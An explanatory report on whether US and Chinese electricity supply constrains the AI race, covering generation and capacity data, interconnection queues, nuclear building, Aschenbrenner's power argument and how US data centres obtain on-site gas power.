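# US and Chinese electricity supply as a constraint on the AI race

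## How American and Chinese electricity supply diverged

The largest AI data centres draw as much electricity as a city, and many people in American technology and government believe that a power shortage will limit how fast the United States can build more of them. Some, including the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in a 2024 essay, argue that power will matter more than chips and that China, which adds power plants much faster, could pull ahead in AI. OpenAI calls China's lead in adding power capacity the "electron gap" (Yew and Wen, 2026, *China's electricity advantage in the AI race*).

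Comparing the two grids requires distinguishing capacity from generation. Capacity is the most power that plants can deliver at one moment, measured in gigawatts (GW). A large nuclear reactor has a capacity of about 1 GW. Generation is the electricity that plants produce over a period, measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). A 1 GW plant running at full power for all 8,760 hours of a year would generate 8.76 TWh, but few plants run constantly. The capacity factor is a plant's actual output as a share of what it would produce at full capacity all year. It is above 90 percent for American reactors and about 13 percent for Chinese solar farms.

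### Twenty-five years of output

In 2000 the United States generated almost three times as much electricity as China. Their output was about equal around 2010, and in 2025 China generated 2.4 times as much as the United States. The American figures below come from the 2018, 2025 and 2026 editions of the *Monthly Energy Review*, published by the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics office. The Chinese figures come from official annual statistics, most recently the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026).

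| Year | US generation (TWh) | China generation (TWh) | US capacity (GW) | China capacity (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 3,800 | 1,360 | 810 | 320 |
| 2010 | 4,130 | 4,210 | 1,040 | 970 |
| 2020 | 4,010 | 7,780 | 1,120 | 2,200 |
| 2024 | 4,300 | 10,090 | 1,230 | 3,350 |
| 2025 | 4,430 | 10,580 | 1,280 | 3,890 |

(Chinese statisticians include the electricity that power plants use themselves and American ones leave it out, so the ratio slightly flatters China.)

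Chinese output grew almost eightfold over the period. American output grew by about 17 percent, nearly all of it before 2005 or after 2020. According to pv magazine (2026), annual US demand rose by a total of 1 percent between 2005 and 2021 and has risen by 8.7 percent since. Peterson's *U.S. electricity generation in 2025 hit a record, again* (2026) reports that generation rose by 2.8 percent in 2025 to a new high. Sales to commercial customers, a group that includes data centres, grew by 2.9 percent, while sales to industry grew by only 0.7 percent. American growth has resumed, but China's output grew faster that year, by 4.8 percent, from a base more than twice as large. EIA's *Solar power generation drives electricity generation growth over the next two years* (January 2026) forecasts that the American power sector will grow by 1.1 percent in 2026 and 2.6 percent in 2027.

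### Why capacity figures mislead

Most accounts of the gap quote capacity, which makes it look much wider than it is. China had 3,348 GW at the end of 2024, as Enerdata reported in *China installs record capacity for solar (+45%) and wind (+18%) in 2024*, and 3,891 GW at the end of 2025, an increase of 543 GW. If the added capacity had run at full power all year, it would have produced about 4,760 TWh, more than the United States generates in a year. Chinese generation actually rose by about 484 TWh, which is an average of 55 GW, or about a tenth of the added capacity.

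Much of the difference comes from the kind of plant added. Solar accounted for 315 GW of the additions and wind for 119 GW, according to pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). Chinese wind farms run at a capacity factor of only about 22 percent. Timing matters too, because a solar farm that opens in December counts in full towards the year's capacity but adds almost nothing to that year's output.

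But China could have generated more electricity than it did. Its thermal plants, most of which burn coal, gained about 95 GW of capacity in 2025 while their output fell by 0.7 percent. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) attributes the fall in fossil generation to record additions of clean power, which outpaced growth in demand. The new plants therefore add far less than 543 GW to Chinese supply, but probably more than 55 GW.

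By the same calculation, the United States added 50 GW of capacity in 2025. This includes 16 GW of batteries, which store electricity rather than generate it and are excluded from the Chinese total. US generation rose by roughly 120 TWh, an average of 14 GW. China therefore added about sixteen times as much generating capacity as the United States, but its generation grew by only about four times as much. Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026) includes the often repeated observation that China has added more capacity since 2021 than the United States has in its history. That comparison similarly overstates the difference in generation.

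### Why American output stayed flat

The simplest explanation is that Americans did not need more electricity. Homes and offices switched to LED lamps and more efficient appliances, and the economy grew mainly in services that use little energy. Majkut (2025), in *An Energy Strategy for National Renewal*, notes that total US energy consumption fell slightly over the two decades while the economy expanded. Modern Power Systems' *Electricity generation in the US reaches historic high* also cites slower industrial growth.

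Aluminium smelting, which takes roughly 14 megawatt-hours a tonne, gives an idea of how much the loss of heavy industry matters. American smelters made about 3.7 million tonnes in 2000 and now make well under 1 million, which removes perhaps 45 TWh of demand, or 1 percent of US generation. Chinese smelters made 45 million tonnes in 2025 and must have used some 600 TWh. The departure of industry from the US therefore explains a modest part of the flat trend in American electricity supply and a larger part of the steep rise in China's.

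Companies in the US kept building power plants, mostly to replace old ones. EIA's capacity tables show that coal fell from 315 GW in 2000 to 170 GW in 2025, while gas rose from 220 to 512 GW and wind and solar together rose from 3 to 310 GW. Coal generation fell from a peak of about 2,000 TWh a year around 2007 to about 648 TWh in 2024 (Voss 2025, *EIA Report Shows Continued Shift in Energy Sources, Rising Energy Prices*).

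The evidence suggests that US electricity supply stayed flat up to about 2020 because demand was weak, not because the country had lost the ability to build. Power companies added a net 166 GW of capacity between 2000 and 2005, nearly all of it gas, because they expected demand to soar. The demand did not come, and several of the builders went bankrupt. In the 2010s, gas, wind and solar capacity grew by 207 GW, but coal and oil plant closures limited the growth in total capacity to 77 GW.

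That record is less informative about today. Majkut argues that replacing coal with gas and renewables left the grid with little spare capacity for large loads that run day and night, such as data centres. Gas plants, solar farms and batteries are also much easier to build than long transmission lines and reactors, and two decades of slack demand gave people little reason to fix the procedures for connecting new plants. Developers planned to add 86 GW of capacity in 2026, only 6.3 GW of it gas, according to EIA figures reported in OK Energy Today's *U.S. Power Grid to Add Record 86 GW of Capacity in 2026* (2026). By the end of April the net increase was 18 GW.

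### The interconnection queue

A company that wants to sell power over the American high-voltage grid first needs permission to connect. The waiting list for that permission is called the interconnection queue. Data centres, which draw power from the grid, go through a separate process. For example, a company might plan a 200-megawatt solar farm in Ohio. Most of Ohio is in the territory of PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen states.

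The developer files a request with a deposit and proof that it controls at least 90 percent of the site. PJM's engineers then do a system impact study, which models how the new plant would affect nearby lines. A facilities study follows, to design and price the equipment the grid would need. The developer has to pay for that equipment but cannot know the cost when it applies.

The bill varies widely between projects. The American Public Power Association, a trade body for publicly owned utilities, summarised 2020 to 2022 cost data from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the main source of statistics on the queue. Upgrades beyond the plant's own substation averaged $71 per kilowatt for projects that completed their studies and $563 for projects that withdrew. At those rates, the bill for the Ohio solar farm would be $14 million or $113 million.

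Many developers withdraw when they see the estimate. Each withdrawal can also affect the studies of the remaining projects, because the engineers had assumed that the withdrawn plant would be built and would pay its share. In one batch covered by PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026), the number of projects fell from 306 in the first phase of study to 216 in the second and 130 in the third. Each round of impact studies took between four and six months on average.

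Projects that remain in the queue sign an interconnection agreement, a contract that fixes the costs and terms of connection. They may still need permits, a buyer for their power and finished grid work. *Queued Up*, Berkeley Lab's annual review of the queue (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), found that the typical time from agreement to operation grew from 11 months for projects finished in 2007 to 35 months for those finished in 2024.

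The lab's latest figures, which the American Public Power Association also summarised, run to the end of 2025:

- Projects with a combined capacity of 2,061 GW were waiting, down from a peak of nearly 2,600 GW two years earlier but still far more than the entire existing fleet.
- The median project took well over three years to get from request to agreement, and more than five to reach operation.
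- Of the capacity that entered the queue between 2000 and 2020, 13 percent was running and 75 percent had withdrawn.

The 2,000 GW in the queue includes many projects that developers never seriously expected to build, because requests used to be cheap. The total therefore doesn't measure how much capacity is held back by paperwork. Wilson (2026), in *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW*, calls the queue a "screening ground" and warns against treating it as a construction forecast.

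Still, the delay keeps some real plants off the grid. An analysis cited by Advanced Energy United (2026), a clean-energy industry group, found that a faster process for just 15 percent of PJM's waiting projects would probably have given the region more than 10 GW of extra capacity. Texas is a better test because its grid operator, ERCOT, is exempt from the federal rules. ERCOT lets plants connect without paying for wider network upgrades, and orders them to cut their output when lines are full. Rand and colleagues found that Texan projects took about 23 months to get an agreement, compared with about 35 for projects elsewhere that sought a similar type of connection. Texas also had the highest completion rate of any region, at 22 percent of capacity. Other things about Texas also make building there easy, so the connection rules don't explain all of the difference.

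Reform has begun elsewhere. In 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power, issued Order 2023. It requires grid operators to study projects in groups, rather than one at a time in order of arrival, and to favour those that are ready to build. Developers must put down larger deposits and pay penalties for withdrawing, and operators must pay penalties for late studies. A federal appeals court upheld the order in July 2026 (Simpser, Bell and Bagshaw, 2026, *Energy Law*). PJM and two operators in the middle of the country have also opened temporary fast tracks for plants they consider essential to reliability.

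The backlog has since shrunk, most sharply in PJM, where Wilson counts a fall from 424 GW in 2023 to 31 GW in June 2026. Part of the drop came from PJM's decision to stop taking new requests in 2022, and its first cycle under the new process immediately brought in 715 projects with more than 200 GW. Tax changes also drove out some projects, according to *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* by Interconnection.fyi, which supplies the lab's data. More encouragingly, four of the large grid operators signed agreements for record amounts of capacity in 2025. It will take several years to see whether those plants get built faster than earlier ones.

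### Reactors

The American difficulty in building shows most plainly in nuclear power. Two pairs of large reactors began construction in the 2010s, both using the AP1000, a new design from the American company Westinghouse. The owners of the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina abandoned their pair in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia finished theirs, but the reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024 instead of 2016 and 2017, and cost more than $30 billion instead of the expected total of roughly $14 billion.

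The causes were much the same at both sites. Westinghouse had not finished the detailed design when construction started, so crews had to redo work as drawings changed. Factories delivered prefabricated sections late or with faults. Hardly anyone in the industry had built a reactor from scratch in decades, and Westinghouse went bankrupt during construction. Each year of delay also added to interest costs.

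In 2025 US companies were preparing to restart three closed reactors with a combined capacity of a little over 2 GW: Palisades in Michigan, Duane Arnold in Iowa and a surviving unit at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. EIA put US nuclear capacity at 96.9 GW in April 2026, within 0.1 GW of a year earlier and slightly below its level in 2000. An executive order of May 2025 called for ten large reactors to be under construction by 2030, and that October the government agreed with Westinghouse's owners on a programme worth at least $80 billion. Even if built on schedule, these reactors would deliver little power before the mid-2030s.

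China operates about sixty nuclear reactors, with a total capacity of 62 GW, and has around thirty more under construction. The government approved at least ten new reactors each year from 2022 to 2025, and Chinese companies usually finish one in five to six years. New designs can take longer, and the first Chinese AP1000, at Sanmen, took about nine years. But the companies kept building afterward, with crews and suppliers who moved from one project to the next. One state company, China General Nuclear, was running 28 reactors at the end of 2024, according to World Nuclear News' *Major Chinese operators report nuclear output for 2024*.

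Nuclear power accounts for very little of the gap in electricity supply. It produced less than 5 percent of China's electricity in 2025, and American reactors still generate far more than China's. China's nuclear output rose by about 34 TWh that year, while its solar output rose by about 334 TWh.

### How China builds ahead of demand

American power companies generally build when they can show that customers will pay. In China, the government sets capacity goals in five-year plans, and the National Energy Administration turns them into yearly guidance for provinces and power companies. These goals work more like a minimum than a forecast. The 2025 guidance called for more than 3,600 GW of total capacity and more than 200 GW of new renewable capacity, according to S&P Global (2025). China reached 3,891 GW and added 434 GW of solar and wind. The plan for 2026 to 2030 targets another 1,500 GW,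 according to Yew and Wen, while the research firm BloombergNEF projects that China will add more than 3,400 GW over five years.

State ownership makes China's rapid expansion of its electricity supply possible. Government companies own the grid and most of the large power plants, and they borrow from state banks at low interest rates. In 2024 the major power companies invested 1.17 trillion yuan (about $163 billion) in power supply, and another 608 billion yuan was invested in the grid, according to Xinhua's *China's installed power generation capacity up 14.6 pct in 2024* (2025). Provincial officials like power plants because building them raises local growth. After power shortages forced factories to shut down in 2021, the central government approved many coal plants to guard against more.

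China's best sites for wind, solar and coal power are in the north and west, but its big cities are near the coast, so a plant built ahead of demand is of little use without a transmission line to carry its power. The national grid company plans these lines itself. One runs about 3,300 kilometres from Xinjiang in the far west to Anhui in the east and can carry 12 GW.

In the United States, the developer of a transmission line needs consent from landowners, federal agencies and each state the line crosses. Developers proposed SunZia, a line of about 900 kilometres from New Mexico to Arizona, in the 2000s and began building it in 2023. It serves the country's largest onshore wind farm, which was due to start commercial operation in 2026. SunZia is an extreme case, but Yew and Wen cite an International Energy Agency estimate that new lines in advanced economies commonly take four to eight years.

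Building power plants ahead of demand is expensive because much of their capacity sits unused. According to Xinhua, Chinese plants ran for an average of 3,119 hours in 2025, a capacity factor of 36 percent. Thermal plants produced a little under half of their potential output. State companies can afford to keep underused plants for years because they borrow cheaply. American investors also built gas plants ahead of demand in the early 2000s, and the bankruptcies that followed are one reason private companies now want a signed customer before they build.

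## The argument that power would decide the race

Aschenbrenner published his argument in June 2024, in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that companies would probably build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the work of a skilled professional, within a few years. Two chapters deal with the electricity needed for clusters, which are large groups of AI chips networked to train or run models. *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* estimates how much power the largest clusters will need and discusses how the United States could supply it. *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that China could build such clusters faster.

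### How large the clusters would be

The computing power used to train the leading models was growing about threefold a year, or tenfold every two years. Aschenbrenner extended that trend from the cluster that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2022. He measured computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip at the time.

| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Comparable to |
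|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 homes |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | a large nuclear reactor |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | a small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | over 20% of US generation |

Aschenbrenner assumes 1 kW per H100-equivalent in the power column. An H100 draws 700 watts, and cooling, networking and storage bring the total to about 1,400 watts. He rounded down to allow for more efficient chips. A cluster of 100 million H100-equivalents would draw 100 GW. Running all year, it would use 876 TWh, about a fifth of the 4,250 TWh he gives for annual US electricity generation. Meeting that demand would take nearly two years of growth in China's generation at the 2025 rate, or seven years of growth in America's.

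The estimate keeps the 1 kW figure fixed until 2030, although newer chips do more computing per watt. Aschenbrenner anticipated this objection, arguing that if efficiency improved unexpectedly, developers would use the same amount of power and get more computing from it. That is true only if they can afford the extra chips, and he already put the cost of the 2030 cluster at more than $1 trillion, so the 100 GW figure depends as much on budgets as on engineering. He also noted that finding the power would be much easier if developers could spread one training run over a hundred sites.

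### Why power ranked above chips

A binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits output, so more of the other inputs would not help. Aschenbrenner thought power was already the binding constraint for clusters of 1 GW and would be more so at 10 GW. Companies had the money and might wait a year for chips, but power, land, permits and construction took much longer. The grid had little spare capacity, and existing customers had locked up much of the supply in long-term contracts. He wondered when technology companies would start buying aluminium smelters for their power contracts. One Canadian smelter, Alouette, uses 930 MW.

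Chips looked easier to supply than power because AI used only a small share of the world's advanced chips. Aschenbrenner estimated that AI chips took up less than 10 percent of leading-edge production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. All the AI chips made in 2024, equivalent to 5 to 10 million H100s, would almost have been enough for the 2028 cluster. A full year of TSMC's leading-edge production, if devoted to AI chips, could have supplied the 2030 cluster.

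But no single cluster gets all the chips, and he also made a forecast for AI as a whole. He expected that by 2028 AI worldwide would need power equal to 20 percent of US generation and chips equal to about 100 percent of TSMC's 2024 leading-edge capacity. The power figure compares world demand with one country's supply. The United States generates about a seventh of the world's electricity, so AI would use around 3 percent of global generation while needing about as many advanced chips as TSMC could make in 2024.

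Aschenbrenner's ranking depends on how fast the supplies of chips and power can grow. TSMC had roughly doubled in five years and would have to expand at least twice as fast, building dozens of factories at about $20 billion each. He expected two specialised steps, making high-bandwidth memory and packaging it with the processor, to be the main limit on chip output in the near term, but he considered both comparatively easy to expand. US electricity generation, by contrast, had grown by barely 5 percent in a decade. This is weaker evidence of a supply limit than it seems, because weak demand caused most of the slow growth.

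### The natural gas calculation

Aschenbrenner proposed natural gas as the solution. The Marcellus and Utica shale fields around Pennsylvania produced about 36 billion cubic feet a day. He estimated that this gas could supply just under 150 GW through simple generators, or 250 GW through combined-cycle plants, which use a gas turbine's exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine. A new well yields about 10 million cubic feet a day. He concluded that 1,200 new wells could power the 100 GW cluster, and that 40 rigs, each drilling three wells a month, could finish them in less than a year.

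Those numbers don't fit together. His own conversion rates imply that the cluster would need more gas:

| Basis for 100 GW | Gas per day (billion cubic feet) | Wells | Time for 40 rigs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's well count | 12 | 1,200 | 10 months |
| His rate for combined-cycle plants | 14.4 | 1,440 | 12 months |
| His rate for simple generators | 24 | 2,400 | 20 months |

Generating 100 GW from 12 billion cubic feet of gas a day would require power plants to turn about two-thirds of the gas's energy into electricity, more than the best combined-cycle plants achieve.

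His estimate of upkeep is further off. He wrote that two new wells a month would replace the gas the cluster burned, but each well produces only about 20 billion cubic feet over its life. Even at 12 billion cubic feet a day, the cluster would burn about 365 billion a month, the lifetime output of 18 wells. At the higher rates, replacing the gas would take 22 to 37 wells a month, which would require about 7 to 12 rigs working permanently instead of the one he allowed for.

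The corrections make the gas more expensive and slower to produce, but Aschenbrenner's main conclusion still holds. The Marcellus had about 80 rigs as recently as 2019, twice the number in 2024, so adding 40 would only return drilling to its earlier level. Even 20 months of drilling is less than the two years he allowed for building combined-cycle plants. He recognised that the plants would be harder to build than the wells, and put their cost at about $100 billion. The calculation shows that the country has enough gas, but not that manufacturers could deliver 100 GW of turbines in time, and turbines later ran short.

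### Could America build, or would China outbuild it?

The two chapters make different arguments. In the chapter on clusters, Aschenbrenner calls the American barriers "entirely self-made". He blames climate commitments, slow permits and utility regulation, and insists that the United States can solve the problem with gas or broad deregulation. The foreign builders he worries about in that chapter are the Gulf states, which were offering AI companies abundant power. He fears that they might seize the data centres or that spies might steal the models.

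In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner noted that in ten years China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States had in total, and he found it plausible that China would "simply outbuild" the United States on the largest clusters. He thought Chinese factories had a reasonable chance of making enough chips with an older manufacturing process, at two to three times the cost for the same performance, though he called how many they could make a critical open question.

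The two chapters can be reconciled if the first is read as a description of what the United States could do and the second as a warning about what will happen if it doesn't. China's advantage then depends on American policy. Based on Aschenbrenner's estimates of drilling and construction times, the United States could remove most of that advantage within two or three years of deciding to. The comparison also exaggerates the advantage because it counts generating capacity rather than electricity generated.

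People often repeat the argument as though it were a single claim, but it contains three:

1. A shortage of power limits how much AI computing the United States can build.
2. Power limits it more than chips do.
3. This favours China.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. A finished data centre in Virginia might wait years for electricity, but if its owner can install the chips in Texas instead, chips may still be the scarcer input nationally. An American power shortage helps China only if Chinese companies have enough chips to use the electricity available to them.

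### Who took up the argument

In late 2024, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, forecast that the largest clusters would need about 5 GW by 2030, a twentieth of Aschenbrenner's figure. AI data centres worldwide might need more than 130 GW of additional power by then, while forecasters expected American generation to grow by only 30 GW.

IFP also emphasised power because, it argued, shortages of memory and chip packaging affect data centres everywhere, whereas power is the main technical barrier particular to the United States. This argument is about where companies will build, so it could be right even if chips limit how much is built worldwide. IFP's examples were a 5 GW campus proposed in Brazil and Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, so it did not assume that the data centres would go to China. It favoured on-site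 generation as the remedy, meaning power plants at the data centre that supply it directly.

In *Abundance* (2025), Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson brought a related idea to a much larger audience. They argue that American permitting and planning rules have made it too hard to build homes, transmission lines and clean power. AI is a minor subject in the book, and their case for faster building does not depend on a race with China.

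Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese industry, sees AI as a long contest without a finish line, in which America builds data centres well but has neglected power generation for two decades, according to TBPN Digest's *Dan Wang's 2025 annual letter* (2026). A longer contest strengthens China's position, because the country that keeps adding power plants gains more from them over ten or twenty years. The race Aschenbrenner describes might end before a reactor approved today was finished.

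AI companies used the argument to make requests of the government. In *Build AI in America* (July 2025), Anthropic estimated that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028. It based this on outside forecasts, such as one of 117 GW worldwide from the research organisation RAND, and on the United States' share of the world's data centre power use, which is almost half. Anthropic expected a single frontier training run to need a 2 GW data centre in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. The 2028 figure is half of Aschenbrenner's for the same year. With a handful of companies competing, training alone would take 20 to 25 GW.

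Since a data centre of this size takes up to two years to build, Anthropic reasoned that developers needed their permits by 2026. It asked the government to lease federal land, where builders can avoid state and local zoning, and to review the environmental effects of data centres in general before anyone chose a site. It also wanted the Energy Department to use its existing powers to approve transmission lines in place of state regulators. Anthropic contrasted American delays with China, where construction permits typically take three to six months to get. But it rejected the view that the United States could not build fast enough, and advised against copying China's methods.

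OpenAI used the term "electron gap" in *Electrons Are Destiny* (September 2025). In October, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2025), wrote to the White House science office asking for a national target of 100 GW of new capacity a year. He pointed out that China had added 429 GW in 2024 and the United States only 51 GW. OpenAI's accompanying post, *Seizing the AI opportunity*, called electrons "the new oil".

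These figures are again for capacity. Lehane also wrote that China's additions made up more than half of global electricity growth and America's 12 percent. Those percentages probably refer to growth in electricity use, because if 51 GW were 12 percent of the world's new capacity, the world would have added 425 GW, less than China added alone. The target is also ambiguous, because 100 GW of gas plants can produce several times as much electricity as 100 GW of solar panels.

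Most of the people making this case stand to gain from it. Lehane asked the White House office to work with Congress on extending a manufacturing tax credit to AI servers and data centres when OpenAI was planning nearly 7 GW of data centres, costing more than $400 billion over three years. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), published by the research group Epoch AI. After writing the essays, Aschenbrenner founded an investment fund that has bought shares in companies that profit from AI construction, including power suppliers. His chapter on clusters ends with a hint to investors that chipmakers' share prices did not yet reflect the coming growth.

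The companies' spending is good evidence that they expect to need the power, but not that China will overtake them. A comparison of whole national grids is a poor measure of how much electricity Chinese AI developers use, though it makes federal help seem more urgent.

### Whether the largest cluster wins

Even if China built the largest cluster, it would lead in AI only if cluster size decides who has the best models. There is a reasonable case that size matters, because a developer can only partly make up for a small cluster by training for longer and keeping the chips busier. OpenAI did both with GPT-4, training for 95 days instead of the 15 used for GPT-3. According to IFP, GPT-4 took about 70 times as much computation as GPT-3, on a cluster only 6 times as fast. IFP calculated that these methods could increase the computation from a cluster by a further factor of 11 at most. Training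 computation was growing fivefold a year, so that increase would cover about 18 months of growth.

But Aschenbrenner attributed at least half of AI progress to better algorithms. He thought the West's lead in algorithms might soon be worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. At a tenfold disadvantage, China would need a 100 GW cluster to match an American one of 10 GW. For this reason, his path for China combined outbuilding the United States with stealing its algorithms, and he devoted another chapter to security at the AI companies. He expected the United States to keep a reasonably comfortable lead if China did not steal the algorithms.

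He also thought AGI would likely need a cluster costing about $100 billion or less. That corresponds to his 2028 cluster, which at 10 GW would use about 2 percent of American electricity. China's construction record looks decisive because of the 100 GW cluster, which was for training and running superintelligence after AGI, or for reaching AGI if it proved harder than expected.

Developments since then have strengthened the case for algorithms. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each. An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations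 a second, so 32,000 of them could perform 10^26 operations in three months. At 1 kW each, they would draw 32 MW, about a thirtieth of the power Aschenbrenner forecast for the 2026 cluster.

Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions that used more, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models doesn't depend on that question. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the scores in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). GPT-4.5 was better than o3 at predicting text after pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. Yet o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's combined index of capabilities, against 137 for GPT-4.5. OpenAI had put o3 through much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for its successes, and this improved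 the score more than GPT-4.5's larger pretraining did.

Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas, generate training data and run reinforcement learning. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a formula in which the rate of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research computing to the power 0.45. Under that formula, a laboratory with ten times the computing power and the same staff would advance 2.8 times as fast. Developing better algorithms therefore depends partly on electricity, and a country with much more computing power could eventually gain the lead in algorithms too.

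Algorithms also spread without theft. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their experiments used about ten million times less computation than a training run of 10^26 operations, so the numbers may not hold for frontier models. But all of these improvements were public, so Chinese developers could use them, and an American lead in algorithms consists only of what the companies have kept secret.

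The race therefore depends more on the total computing that a country's leading developers can use than on the size of any one cluster. Total computing is easier to power because it can be spread out. A 100 GW cluster needs a fifth of America's electricity at one site or a few linked ones, while experiments and customer services can run in dozens of places, wherever the local grid has spare capacity. Developers can also take a larger share of existing computing. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

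## How US data centres have obtained power

A data centre needs a large-load connection to draw electricity from the grid. The local utility studies whether its power supply, lines and substations can serve the site, then orders any missing equipment. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, the wait can reach seven years, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS reports that developers care far more about speed-to-power, the time from choosing a site to having electricity there, than about the price of power or land.

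### Evidence of a shortage

By October 2025, developers had asked to connect 143.5 GW of data centres in Texas, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), although the record demand on the state's main grid is 85.9 GW. Many of these requests are speculative, as are many requests to connect power plants. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, by Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), reports that one Ohio utility had 35 GW of requests in mid-2024, 68 percent of them from developers who did not control the land they proposed to build on. The three write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centres.

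Equipment backlogs are better evidence, because manufacturers take deposits. According to *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), another SemiAnalysis report, gas turbines and the transformers that connect power plants to the grid now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. The report also describes utilities that promise a customer 500 MW for 2027 and later delay it to 2029, usually without paying a penalty.

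PJM, the largest US grid operator, is also short of power plants. It holds auctions in which it pays plants to be available in a future year, and the annual cost rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in 2025. In the auction for 2027–28, PJM fell about 6.5 GW short of its target, leaving a reserve margin (capacity above expected peak demand) of 14.4 percent instead of 20 percent. The target is meant to limit supply shortfalls to one in ten years, so missing it makes blackouts more likely.

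New plants will not close the gap quickly. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect American data centres to add 21 GW of demand in 2026, and the grid to gain barely 15 GW that operators can count on when it is most strained. Most of the new capacity is solar, and the grid operator PJM counts only 13 percent of a solar farm's capacity as reliable, compared with 78 percent for a gas plant. On these figures, the country will run out of spare capacity in 2027.

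Works in Progress argues instead that America has enough electricity but not enough grid connections. In 2024, 42 percent of the capacity on the Texas grid sat unused half the time. Both accounts can be right, because a grid can have spare power for most of the year but none on a hot evening.

CSIS wrote in 2025 that the biggest cloud companies could not get enough electricity for the chips they already owned. Late that year Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips in inventory that it could not plug in. He blamed a lack of finished buildings close to power, so slow construction was part of the problem.

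### Gas plants at the data centre

On-site generation has been the quickest way to bypass the grid. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 2024, the grid could reportedly supply only 8 MW. xAI rented gas turbines and engines small enough to move by truck, and eventually installed 422 MW of turbines. The company brought 140 MW of data centre capacity online in 122 days, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

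Companies that buy equipment wait longer than those that rent it. Pandey and colleagues gave these figures at the end of 2025:

| Equipment | Size of each unit | Cost per kW | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbines adapted from jet engines | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months |
| Industrial turbines | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months |
| Piston engines | 3–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months |

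The large turbines that utilities use burn less gas than smaller ones for the same electricity. However, manufacturers were taking orders for delivery in 2028 and 2029, and a plant takes about two more years to build. GE Vernova plans to raise production to 24 GW a year, far below the 60 GW it shipped in 2001, shortly before the market collapsed. Most of the blades come from only four Western companies, and they contain yttrium, a metal whose export China controls.

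A data centre without a grid connection also has to provide its own spare capacity. One that needs 200 MW might install 26 engines of 11 MW each, run 23 of them at about 80 percent and keep three in reserve for breakdowns and maintenance. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has more than 500 engines. Some companies save money by tolerating more interruptions. Meta designs many of its AI sites to run 99 percent of the time, whereas data centres traditionally aimed for 99.999 percent.

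Air pollution permits can take a year or more. xAI put the power plant for its second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2, nearby in Mississippi, where the turbines could run without an air permit for up to 12 months as temporary equipment. The state approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines in March 2026, and opponents are challenging the earlier exemption in federal court. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, spiked near the first Colossus after turbines arrived there.

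Fuel cells avoid most of that pollution because they turn gas into electricity without burning it. Crews can install them in weeks, but they cost $3,000 to $4,000 per kW, about twice as much as turbines, and the cells need replacing every five or six years. Bloom Energy, the main supplier, expected to have capacity to make 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico and a Nebius site in New Jersey both switched to Bloom's fuel cells when permits for more polluting equipment were delayed.

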